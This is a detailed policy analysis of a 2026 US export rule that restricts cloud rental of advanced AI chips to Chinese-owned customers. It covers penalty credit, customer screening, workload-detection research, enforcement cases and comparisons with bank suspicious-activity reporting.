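Suppose a provider in Norway buys 5,000 H100s for European customers and a year later decides to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The original export was legal, but the provider now needs a license because it is changing what the chips are used for. It would need one even if it had bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with the American exporter. The rule would otherwise mostly concern companies that sell chips, but this provision means a cloud provider can break it by signing up a customer.

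BIS also removed an exemption that might have helped foreign providers. Foreign-made goods with only a small share of controlled American parts normally fall outside US export regulations, but a covered American chip stays under the new control even after a manufacturer builds it into a foreign-made server.

A provider needs no license under section 744.24 when a customer uses the computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose social media posts or products in an online shop, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. This is the one exception based on the customer's use, and for other uses the rule covers running models as well as training them.

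A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. They are not exempt from section 744.24, so an American provider with a data center in Singapore still has to watch how much computing it rents to Chinese customers.

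#### Services that were already running

Some data centers were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies when the rule came out. They have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

Oddly, BIS threatens these providers in that sentence with trouble obtaining chips later, rather than with a fine. This is possibly because an existing service involves no new export and no change of use, so an ordinary penalty would be harder to justify. If losing access to chips is the only penalty, a discount on fines gives a provider no reason to come forward. However, a provider that depends on new Nvidia chips may fear losing access to them more than it fears a fine.

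BIS also makes several claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". Part of the disagreement may be over whom a chip is for. The rule's introduction describes existing law as requiring a license to export advanced chips "for" entities based in D:5 countries. That might cover a cluster that a provider bought specifically to serve one Chinese company, even though the provider kept the chips. Wiley says that export controls did not bar data centers from providing this kind of remote access before the rule.

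A provider with old Chinese contracts therefore doesn't know whether it has anything to disclose. If BIS is right, some of those contracts may involve violations, and disclosing them could earn the provider credit. But disclosure would draw an investigator's attention to lawful business if Wiley is right.

### Screening and disclosure under the new rule

BIS expects providers to screen their customers. According to the rule's summary, data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must "perform robust due diligence" on their customers as part of complying with the new control. This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or a D:5 country.

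This seems to fall short of a separate duty to have a compliance program, like the one the Bank Secrecy Act imposes on banks. A provider that screens nobody but has no Chinese customers does not seem to have violated any license requirement. If it has a large Chinese customer, however, BIS can treat the lack of screening as willful avoidance of the facts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already required screening in one narrower setting. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, issued in January 2026, set conditions under which BIS would consider licenses for certain chips. One is that the buyer screens its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote access.

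The November rule's summary does not mention self-disclosure. The rule amends ten parts of the export regulations, but not Part 764, which contains the disclosure procedure, or Part 766, which contains the penalty guidelines. BIS's usual rules for companies that disclose violations, or deliberately choose not to, therefore apply to a provider that rents 1,000 chips to a Chinese company without the required license. Disclosing the violation would halve the provider's highest possible base penalty.

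The amount BIS would halve is less certain. BIS bases its penalties on the value of the transaction, but a provider that changes the use of its chips hasn't sold them, so there is no sale price to use. At an assumed $25,000 each, 1,000 H100s are worth $25 million, while a month's rent at an assumed $2 an hour each comes to about $1.5 million. The base penalty could differ by a factor of 17 depending on whether BIS uses the chips' value or the month's rent.

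### Supporters and critics

In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), arguing that China had exploited such loopholes for years and that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The basic argument for the rule is hard to fault, since stopping a developer from buying a chip achieves little if it can rent one.

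The rule may cost the industry a lot. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. That figure covers only about two weeks, and some of the delayed business may go ahead once BIS grants licenses.

SemiAnalysis also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. That is roughly a million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling. The rental rule does not cover chips already there. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad, although running a model abroad also requires a license above the threshold.

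The law firm Morrison Foerster says some of the rule's changes were unexpected and will have major implications for many industries, and it suggests that companies consider objecting, directly or through their trade associations. BIS enforces the rule but did not write it, and its press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. The outside drafting may help explain why basic questions, such as how to add up the threshold, are still open.

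### The 2024 proposal to identify customers

The November rule concerns restricted customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a much broader rule that would have required American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers and report some of them.

The proposal rested on two executive orders, both issued under the main sanctions statute. President Trump signed the first in January 2021, after foreign hackers had rented American servers to hide their attacks. It directed Commerce to make providers verify who their foreign customers were. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI directed Commerce to also make providers report foreign customers that train large models.

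Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. It would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identity of the customer and its ultimate owners. Foreign resellers would have had to do the same. Commerce could have exempted a provider that ran a good enough program against abuse of its services. That exemption would have been a more definite reward for a compliance program than anything OFAC or BIS offers.

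A provider would also have had to report, generally within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign person train a large AI model that might help with malicious cyber activity. The report would have included the customer's identity and details of the training run, such as the expected number of operations and the start and end dates. Until Commerce set its own definition, Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. The November rule's threshold works out to less than a hundredth of that speed, counting 16-bit operations. The proposal would therefore have covered far fewer training runs than the November rule does, but it would have applied to customers in any foreign country.

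Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. His own 2021 order remained in effect, so Commerce could still require providers to identify their customers, but it appears not to have issued a final rule. As a result, American providers have no general duty to identify their foreign customers or to tell the government about a large training run.

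### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the main export control statute so that BIS could regulate a foreign person's remote access to a controlled item as well as the item's export. It would not ban any rentals by itself, because BIS would first have to write the rules.

BIS has since done part of this without the bill, which probably makes the bill less urgent. The bill would still cover remote access to chips that were never exported, such as one in a Virginia data center. A clear statutory power would also help BIS if a provider challenged the November rule's broad reading of "transfer" in court.

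The Senate appears not to have voted on the bill. It also did not pass an earlier version that the House approved in September 2024. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Three meanings of prohibited training

People who talk about catching "prohibited training" in the cloud can mean quite different things:

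| Meaning | What makes the training prohibited | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A barred end use | The model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | In force, as BIS explained in May 2025 |
| Unlicensed computing for a restricted customer | The customer or its parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country, and it gets more than 12,000,000 TPP from a foreign data center | In force since November 19, 2026 |
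| A ban on training as such | The model is too large or too capable, whoever trains it | Proposed, but not law |

A provider needs a license to rent 1,000 H100s in Norway to a Chinese carmaker, even for training a harmless parking assistant, because the carmaker is a restricted customer. An American provider cannot knowingly rent even 50 chips to a Chinese developer for a military intelligence model, because that end use is barred, although the rental is far too small for the November rule to apply. A French company can train the most powerful model in the world on rented chips without breaking either rule, as long as the model isn't for a barred use.

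Only a ban on training itself would cover the French company. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. A customer with 758 H100s, running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, would reach that limit in about 39 days. To enforce the ban, a cloud provider would have to track how long each customer trains as well as how many chips the customer rents. Nationality would no longer help the provider decide which customers to watch.

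## Whether penalty credit would lead cloud providers to screen customers

The November 2026 rule depends on how much computing a customer rents and whether the customer or its ultimate parent is based in China or another restricted place. A cloud provider knows from its own bills how much a customer rents, but it has to find out where the customer and its parent are based, and a customer with something to hide will try to prevent that.

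### What a provider can see

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed customer screening modeled on the checks banks do. A provider would identify any customer renting enough computing to train a leading AI model, along with the customer's directors and beneficial owners (the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and watch for usage that didn't match the stated purpose. Egan and Heim expected ownership details to be easy to get, since customers already give them to their banks.

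*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and co-authors, describes what providers already record. It draws on interviews and on the privacy policies of large providers such as Amazon and smaller ones such as Lambda and FluidStack.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment card, internet address, login times | Yes | Much of it |
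| Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, probably at some cost in speed |
| The customer's code and data | No, by design | The provider can't normally check |

A provider can calculate the most training a customer could have done from billing records alone. If a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 60 days, the chips can perform about 10^25 operations at their top 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^24 at 40 percent of that speed. The customer may have run several smaller jobs instead, but it can't have run a bigger one on those chips.

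Unfortunately, the records that are hard to fake describe the machines, while the ones that identify the customer are easy to fake.

### Telling training from other work

Under the November rule, a provider doesn't need to know what most customers use its chips for, because the rule covers running models as well as training them. The provider would need to know if a Chinese customer claimed the exception for recommender systems, or if a future law banned large training runs.

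Training a large model leaves a recognizable pattern. Thousands of chips stay busy for weeks, exchange data in regular ways and send little to the outside internet. *Governing Through the Cloud* reports that researchers had built classifiers that told AI workloads apart with 95 percent accuracy, but it warns that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 rentals are prohibited training, and the classifier misclassifies 5 percent of the prohibited rentals and 5 percent of the rest. It would flag 95 prohibited rentals and 495 innocent ones, so about five in six flags would be false.

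Newer methods do better, at least on a small scale. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the electric current feeding a single Nvidia H200 chip. Five seconds of data were enough to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The paper also tested four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector hardened against disguises, but not shown the one being tested, still caught at least 99 percent of the training.

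The overhead of screening matters too. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes an earlier method that recognized inference with 87 to 93 percent accuracy but added 1,200 to 5,300 percent overhead, which no paying customer would accept. The paper's own method uses readings that don't slow the chip, and its test data include 59 disguised training jobs.

Some of this research assumes that the data center's operator may be dishonest. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) starts from the problem that today's chips provide few readings an outsider can trust if the operator has tampered with them. A regulator deciding whether a provider deserves credit for its monitoring would face this problem, though an honest provider checking its own hardware would not.

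None of these methods can identify who owns the customer or whether a model is for the military.

### Resellers, shell companies and split accounts

*Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) points out that a customer who can afford to train a leading model can also afford fake identification, shell companies and disguised internet addresses. Chip smugglers already use front companies, which could presumably open cloud accounts too. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a California company, ALX Solutions, that was founded 20 days after BIS began requiring licenses for the chips it allegedly smuggled. In another case, the defendants allegedly bought chips through a Florida company, Janford Realtor, using fake contracts that named users in Malaysia and Thailand.

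Resellers make concealment easier because the provider may know only the reseller. Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone who sublets the computing. The November rule covers indirect access, but a provider violates the rule only if it knows, in the law's broad sense, who the end user is.

A customer can also split its rental among several accounts or providers to stay below a threshold, just as some bank customers break up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. A provider can often link accounts that share a payment card or exchange a lot of data, but it can't see what a customer rents elsewhere, and antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that would let providers learn that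 they share a customer close to the threshold without showing each other their customer lists.

Providers also have a reason to split up their computing. BIS adds together the computing at linked data centers, so Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

Journalists have found Chinese organizations renting chips they could not import. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a speech recognition company on the Entity List, had rented access to Nvidia A100s. In August 2024, Reuters found public tender documents in which at least 11 Chinese entities sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 through a Chinese intermediary on an Amazon Web Services account with access to A100s and H100s.

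The Wall Street Journal described a more elaborate case in June 2025. Four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train models on about 300 rented servers. The company had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When the data center's operator became uneasy about that arrangement, the Chinese company set up a Malaysian company with local directors. A provider checking only the name on the contract would have found a Malaysian firm.

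In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies get around the export controls.

Most of these rentals were probably legal at the time, so they are poor evidence of how often customers break the rules. But they show that customers already used resellers and foreign subsidiaries before they had much to hide.

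### SAP, Microsoft and Amazon

No provider has yet settled a case under the November rule. The closest precedents are cases in which three technology companies failed to block sanctioned customers and reported the violations themselves.

The most relevant case is that of SAP, the German business software company, because part of it concerned cloud services. Between about 2010 and 2017, SAP and its resellers supplied software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times. Cloud companies that SAP had bought also let about 2,360 people in Iran use services hosted in the United States. SAP found in checks before and after the purchases that these companies had weak sanctions controls, but it let them operate separately. Its internal auditors had pointed out as early as 2006 that it wasn't checking which countries downloads went to.

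SAP disclosed the violations to the Justice Department, OFAC and BIS. In April 2021 it agreed to pay more than $8 million, including $5.14 million in profits that it gave up under its non-prosecution agreement. It had also spent more than $27 million to fix the problem. It blocked Iranian internet addresses, closed thousands of accounts, automated screening at the cloud companies, and suspended resellers that had sold to Iran.

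Microsoft's case shows how resellers weaken screening. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, mostly involving blocked Russian companies and customers in Crimea. Microsoft sold much of the software and services through resellers and didn't always learn who the final customer was. Even when it had the names, its screening missed some in Cyrillic or Chinese characters, along with some subsidiaries of sanctioned companies. Employees in Russia also deliberately bypassed the screening, in one instance using a pseudonym for a customer Microsoft had already rejected.

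Microsoft disclosed this and in April 2023 agreed to pay about $3.3 million, nearly $3 million of it to OFAC. The OFAC fine was about a quarter of the $12.1 million in sales and roughly half the highest base penalty for a disclosed, non-egregious case. Microsoft's new system combines what the company knows about a customer in one profile and screens it continuously. Microsoft's staff also research who owns its customers more thoroughly.

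Amazon's case was mostly about retail orders. From 2011 to 2018, it accepted orders from people in Crimea, Iran and Syria, from people on OFAC's list, and from embassies of sanctioned countries. Its software recognized "Crimea" but not "Krimea". Amazon disclosed the violations and paid $134,523 in July 2020, half the value of the orders. That was about 11 seconds of its revenue that year. It also hired more compliance staff, improved its automated screening and built custom lists to catch variant spellings.

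All three companies had some screening before their violations were discovered and built much better screening afterward, mostly before they settled. That fits OFAC's practice of rewarding companies for fixing compliance problems. But the prospect of credit did not get SAP to fix a problem its auditors had found years earlier. SAP also spent more than three times as much on fixes as it paid in penalties, so a discount on those penalties could not have covered the cost. SAP may have been more worried about criminal charges, or about customers who wanted a supplier without sanctions trouble.

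These cases can't show how many firms screened well from the start, because a firm whose screening worked has nothing to settle.

### What providers do now

Large and small providers collect similar basic information about their customers, but there is little public evidence of how carefully they check it. *Governing Through the Cloud* bases its account of their technical monitoring on interviews with six commercial providers, conducted up to February 2024. The interviews suggest that providers often already study usage patterns to improve their services, so they would not have to build monitoring from scratch. They can also cut off an account whenever they choose.

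Microsoft publicly called for know-your-customer rules for AI computing in 2023. At the same time, providers have been selling "confidential computing", which uses chip features to keep even the provider from seeing a customer's data. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the same technology could eventually let customers prove facts about a training run without revealing their code.

Morrison Foerster advises providers to check where users log in from, keep records of who used which machines, and write audit and suspension rights into their contracts. Some providers probably have not adopted these measures, since the firm sees a need to recommend them.

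The reaction to the November rule is better evidence of what providers know. SemiAnalysis's estimate of $12.58 billion in delayed or canceled business suggests that many providers already knew which of their big customers were Chinese, since they couldn't otherwise have dropped them for that reason. The providers were reacting to a new license requirement, and the credit for compliance programs had not changed.

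### Would the credit pay for the screening?

For penalty credit to make providers screen, four things have to be true:

1. A provider that serves a prohibited customer is likely to be penalized.
2. Screening lowers the expected penalty.
3. The saving is larger than the cost of screening, including the lost business.
4. Competitors face the same rule, so the rejected customer can't simply go to one of them.

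The chance of a penalty is hard to judge for a rule this new. BIS does inspect foreign sites, and ALX Solutions failed one such check in Singapore. But counting chips won't reveal who is renting them, because rented chips stay where they are supposed to be. BIS would have to learn about a hidden tenant from access records, an employee, a reseller or a journalist. It has more money to investigate, since Congress raised its budget for fiscal year 2026 by 23 percent. Egan and Heim's history of bank regulation suggests that enforcement affects compliance. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

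Besides fines, foreign cloud providers risk being put on the Entity List. BIS warns in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it may list foreign companies for helping to train models that could support weapons or military intelligence, even if they broke no rule. A listed provider would struggle to buy American chips, and no penalty schedule offers credit against a listing.

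Screening lowers the expected penalty if it keeps prohibited customers out. The penalty credit is a separate and smaller benefit because it applies only to violations that happen despite the screening, so a provider with better screening uses it less often.

The staff time for screening would cost little compared with what a large customer pays. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, a customer with 758 H100s, just under the threshold, pays about $13.3 million a year. Spending $50,000 to investigate its owners would cost less than half a percent of that. Banks have a much heavier burden because they check nearly every customer. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022.

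Turning customers away costs much more. Suppose a prohibited customer wants 1,000 H100s for a year, which would bring in $17.5 million in rent and, at an assumed 30 percent margin, about $5.3 million in profit. Suppose also that BIS bases the fine on the chips' assumed value of $25 million, that screening stops four in five such customers, and that BIS takes a quarter off the fine for each one that gets through. Per prohibited applicant, the averages are:

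| | Expected fine without screening | Expected fine with screening | Saving | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of detection | $2.5 million | $0.4 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| 20% chance of detection | $5 million | $0.75 million | $4.25 million | $4.2 million |
| 10% chance, and the case is egregious only if the provider didn't screen | $5 million | $0.4 million | $4.6 million | $4.2 million |

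In the first row, a provider that cares only about money would not screen. The credit accounts for $125,000 of the $2.1 million saving, so doubling it would not change the provider's decision. Screening becomes barely worthwhile if the chance of detection doubles, or if the provider expects BIS to treat never having screened as egregious and double the base penalty. If penalty credit influences providers, it will probably be through BIS's decision about whether a case is egregious rather than through a percentage off the fine.

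The credit would also be worthless to a careful provider fooled by forged papers, since that provider probably owes no penalty under the November rule. Credit for a good compliance program is more useful under sanctions law, where OFAC can still fine such a provider.

Competing providers don't all face the same rule. A Chinese company turned away in Norway can apparently rent the same chips in Virginia without a license. It could also use chips already in China, or a foreign provider that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has little chance of investigating. Heim and Egan warned in 2023 that strict American controls could push customers toward less regulated countries. The November rule does apply to foreign-owned providers abroad, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips. These measures may help, but a discount on fines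 doesn't help an honest provider that loses a contract because a competitor is less careful.

### The provider that doesn't look

Screening can also turn a lawful rental into an unlawful one. Suppose a provider has rented 1,000 H100s to a Singapore company for months, then learns in a routine check that the customer's parent is in Beijing. The provider may not have been violating the law before the check, but now it needs a license to keep the customer. This is a version of Arlen's problem, that a firm can increase its own liability by monitoring itself. It is worse here because whether the provider has committed a violation depends on what it knows.

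The usual reply is that deliberate ignorance is no defense, because BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) describes the first settlement based on that kind of awareness, a July 2025 case in which Cadence paid $140 million in combined civil and criminal penalties. Cadence's customer was a military university using another name.

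The Cadence penalty is less of a warning to cloud providers than its size suggests. Some of Cadence's employees in China knew who the customer was, so the case doesn't show what would happen to a provider that didn't know because it hadn't checked.

BIS's May 2025 guidance on diverted chips probably does more to discourage ignorance. It lists 11 warning signs, and one is that a company can't determine where its customer or the customer's parent is headquartered. Another, for companies that sell chips to cloud providers, is that the provider can't or won't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A provider that never asks where its users are headquartered may therefore have trouble buying chips, even if BIS never investigates it. Morgan Lewis adds that a signed statement from the customer may not be enough if other facts suggest otherwise.

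A provider therefore has good reason to ask who owns a large customer and to follow up on anything odd, such as a month-old company whose bills are paid from Beijing. It has much less reason to investigate further when the answers look plausible. The company in the Wall Street Journal's report was registered in Malaysia and had Malaysian directors. A provider that accepted those facts at face value might be safe, while one that traced the offshore parent would have found a problem it had to deal with. Extra credit could reward the second provider, but BIS would have to promise it in advance, and it has not.

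### Screening as a license condition

BIS can avoid much of this by making screening a condition of getting the chips, as it did in its January 2026 policy on certain chips for China. That policy requires "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures (Federal Register, 2026). It also restricts remote service for users located in, or with owners in, eight places that include China, Russia and Iran (Morrison Foerster).

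A provider that accepts such a condition and then doesn't screen has broken its license, even if every customer is harmless. BIS can check by asking to see the procedures and records, much as a bank regulator does, without having to find a hidden tenant or prove what the provider knew. In the earlier example, the provider had a 10 percent chance of getting caught with a prohibited customer, but an inspector who visits once a year would almost certainly notice if there were no screening at all.

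The inspector would have more trouble recognizing bad screening, because "rigorous" is not a precise standard and a provider could keep orderly files on shell companies without learning who owns them. Penalty credit could still help, since it would give a provider that finds a flaw in its own screening a reason to report it before the inspector arrives.

License conditions also bind only providers that need a license. A provider that wants to serve large Chinese customers from abroad has to apply for one, and BIS can add a screening condition. A provider that says it has no such customers doesn't have to apply, even though one may be hidden among its tenants. Export licenses don't cover chips in American data centers, or most chips that American-owned providers install in Singapore and Malaysia. The 2024 proposal on customer identification would have covered both gaps.

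## Whether cloud providers would report suspected prohibited training

A provider that screens its customers will sometimes find one that looks suspicious. It can report the customer to the government, end the contract quietly, or keep serving the customer. The effect of penalty credit on that choice depends on whether the provider itself has broken a rule, only the customer has, or the provider merely suspects a violation.

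### When the provider has broken a rule itself

Suppose a provider in Norway has rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for a year without a license. It knew enough about the customer's owners to be liable, and BIS hasn't noticed. Credit for self-disclosure would directly benefit this provider by reducing the penalty it could face. Its disclosure would also alert BIS to the customer, since the provider could hardly describe the violation without naming the company.

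Bosch's case gives a rough idea of the price. BIS (2026) fined Bosch half of its $72,369,361 in sales to Huawei, but suspended about $3.6 million of the fine as credit for the profits that Bosch paid to the Justice Department. Bosch therefore paid about $36.2 million in total, or 50 percent of those sales. Without the credit, it would have paid $39.8 million, or 55 percent.

To apply that ratio to the Norwegian provider, assume the following:

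1. BIS values the violation at the price of the chips, $25,000 each, or $25 million.
2. If the provider discloses, it pays half of that, as Bosch did. That is $12.5 million.
3. If it stays silent and gets caught, it pays the full $25 million, the highest base penalty for an undisclosed, non-egregious case.
4. It ends the rental either way and has no other costs.
5. Prosecutors bring no charges either way.

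The disclosure inequality implies that disclosing is cheaper than staying silent if the chance of detection is above 50 percent, which is the $12.5 million penalty with disclosure divided by the $25 million penalty without it. If BIS based the penalties on a year's rent of $17.5 million instead of the chip price, both would shrink by the same proportion and the break-even chance would still be 50 percent.

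The third assumption matters a good deal more. Here is what happens when only that one changes:

| Penalty if caught | Why it might be this much | Break-even chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| $18.75 million | BIS takes a quarter off for cooperation | 67% |
| $25 million | Full value of the chips | 50% |
| $50 million | BIS finds the case egregious | 25% |

The bottom row applies only if disclosing persuades BIS that the case is not egregious. If BIS would find the case egregious anyway, disclosing could cost $25 million and the break-even chance would return to 50 percent.

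A hidden tenant is hard to find, so the chance of detection might be nearer 10 percent. At 10 percent, the provider does better by staying silent in all three rows. To change that, the penalty for getting caught would have to reach $125 million, or five times the value of the chips, but the statute caps it at twice their value.

The fourth and fifth assumptions are the weakest. A provider that stays silent might keep the customer. At a 30 percent margin, another year of rent is worth about $5.3 million in profit, and counting that as a cost of disclosure raises the break-even chance from 50 to 71 percent. But a provider that goes on serving a customer it knows it can't lawfully serve is acting willfully, which can be a crime. A foreign provider could also be put on the Entity List and lose its supply of American chips. Fear of prosecution and of losing chips is probably a better reason to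 disclose than a reduced fine.

### When only the customer has broken a rule

If a customer gave the provider forged ownership papers, and the provider asked sensible questions but learned the truth only months later, the provider probably has not violated the November rule, because it lacked knowledge. A provider could be in the same position under a future ban on large training runs if a customer lied about the size of its run.

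The provider faces no penalty, so BIS cannot offer to reduce one in exchange for a report. The agency offers only credit for tips about other companies, which a firm can use only if it later faces an enforcement case of its own.

Credit for a tip is worth very little to most providers. Suppose a provider sees a 5 percent chance of facing a $10 million penalty and expects BIS to take 10 percent off for a successful tip. If half of such tips succeed, the credit is worth $25,000 on average. These figures are guesses, and BIS has never published a percentage for the credit, but a lawyer's bill for preparing the tip could easily be larger.

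The provider has a strong reason to stop serving the customer, since it now knows who the customer is. Its easiest option is to close the account without telling BIS. The customer can then try another provider, using more convincing documents.

### When there is only suspicion

In most cases, a cloud provider will probably suspect prohibited training without being able to confirm it. For example, a two-month-old company might rent 700 chips, run them around the clock for six weeks, and give vague answers about its investors. It could be a front for a Chinese developer or an ordinary startup with a nervous founder.

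The tip credit is worth even less here, because a provider earns it only if its tip leads to an enforcement action. If only one tip in six is right, as with the hypothetical classifier that flagged five innocent rentals for every prohibited one, the credit's value falls from $25,000 to about $8,000.

Reporting can also increase a provider's legal risk. If a provider tells BIS about its suspicions and then keeps renting to the customer, it has created evidence that it was aware of a high probability of a violation, which is how BIS defines knowledge. So it may have to drop a customer that is probably innocent, or keep renting at that risk until BIS answers.

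The report could still be useful to the government. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted American companies from reporting their owners, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). If the suspicious startup is a Delaware company, the provider's file may include ownership details that are not in any federal register.

### How banks report their customers

Banks have dealt with suspected wrongdoing by customers for decades, and the law requires them to report it. A bank must file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves criminal money, is meant to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, or has no apparent lawful purpose. It generally has 30 days to file after noticing the facts, and it doesn't have to show that anyone committed a crime.

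Two further rules make the duty workable. The customer can't successfully sue the bank over a report, and the bank may not tell the customer that it filed one. In September 2026 bank regulators clarified that the secrecy rule covers only the report and anything that would reveal it. Morrison Foerster explains that a bank may still ask what a payment is for, or tell a customer that it has restricted an account over suspected fraud. A cloud provider under a similar rule could ask what a training run is for without revealing that it had filed a report.

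The duty produces many reports. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in that year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Financial firms also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which they must file whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash.

Investigators often search these filings but start few cases from them. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service searched them in 94 percent of its cases in fiscal year 2025 (IRS, 2026). Only 11.7 percent of its investigations began with a filing. Nine-tenths of those began with a suspicious activity report, so such reports started about one investigation in ten. For the FBI, FinCEN gives only the share of active investigations linked to a filing, which was 38.8 percent for complex financial crime and 15.1 percent for international terrorism.

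Critics consider this a poor return. The Cato Institute's Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, compares his estimate of 275 IRS investigations that began with a report to the total number of filings and the $59 billion a year that financial firms reportedly spend on compliance. The comparison is a bit unfair because the 275 figure corresponds to investigations that began with a suspicious activity report, while most of the 28.7 million filings are routine cash reports. Still, there were about 17,000 suspicious activity reports for each IRS investigation that began with one. Other agencies also start cases from these reports, but nobody has published a total.

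Anthony's better argument is that if investigators mostly use the reports after they already suspect someone, they could get the same records with a warrant. But in FinCEN's own survey, 90 percent of the users who responded said the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN cautions that low response rates may limit the survey's usefulness.

The argument is weaker for cloud computing. A tax investigator can start from a tax return, but BIS has no similar record that would point it to a hidden tenant in a Norwegian data center, and a warrant doesn't help until BIS knows whose records to ask for. A report that starts a case is therefore more useful to BIS than to a tax investigator.

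A rule that made cloud providers report every training run above a certain size would resemble the cash reports more than suspicious activity reports. Financial firms filed about 167 million cash reports in ten years, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Law enforcement opened about 5.4 percent of them in FinCEN's portal, according to regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been $72,880 by 2023, and firms would have filed at least 90 percent fewer reports a year.

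A computing threshold would go out of date much faster than a dollar threshold, because chips improve faster than prices rise. But few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips at once, so a provider might file dozens of reports a year, while a large bank files many thousands.

### Takáts's model of crying wolf

Millions of reports are expensive to file and can also leave the government knowing less, as Takáts (2011) showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, a bank has some idea how suspicious each transaction is, and the government relies on the bank's reports to choose what to investigate. The government can't observe the bank's judgment, so it can only fine the bank when an unreported transaction turns out to be money laundering. As the fine rises, the bank protects itself by also reporting transactions it considers less suspicious. In the extreme it reports everything, and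 its reports no longer help the government choose what to investigate.

An invented example shows the effect on cloud providers. Suppose providers have 1,000 large rentals among them:

- 10 look very odd, and half of these are prohibited training;
- 90 look slightly odd, and 2 percent are prohibited;
- 900 look ordinary, and 0.1 percent are prohibited.

Suppose each report costs a provider $5,000, and the government has a 10 percent chance of discovering a prohibited rental that nobody reported. A provider then reports a rental whenever the fine, multiplied by 10 percent and by the chance that the rental is prohibited, exceeds $5,000. Suppose also that the government has time to investigate only ten reports, and that all reports look alike to it.

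| Fine for failing to report | Reports filed | Share that are right | Prohibited rentals found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| $10 million | 100 | 6.8% | 0.7 |
| $100 million | 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.08 |

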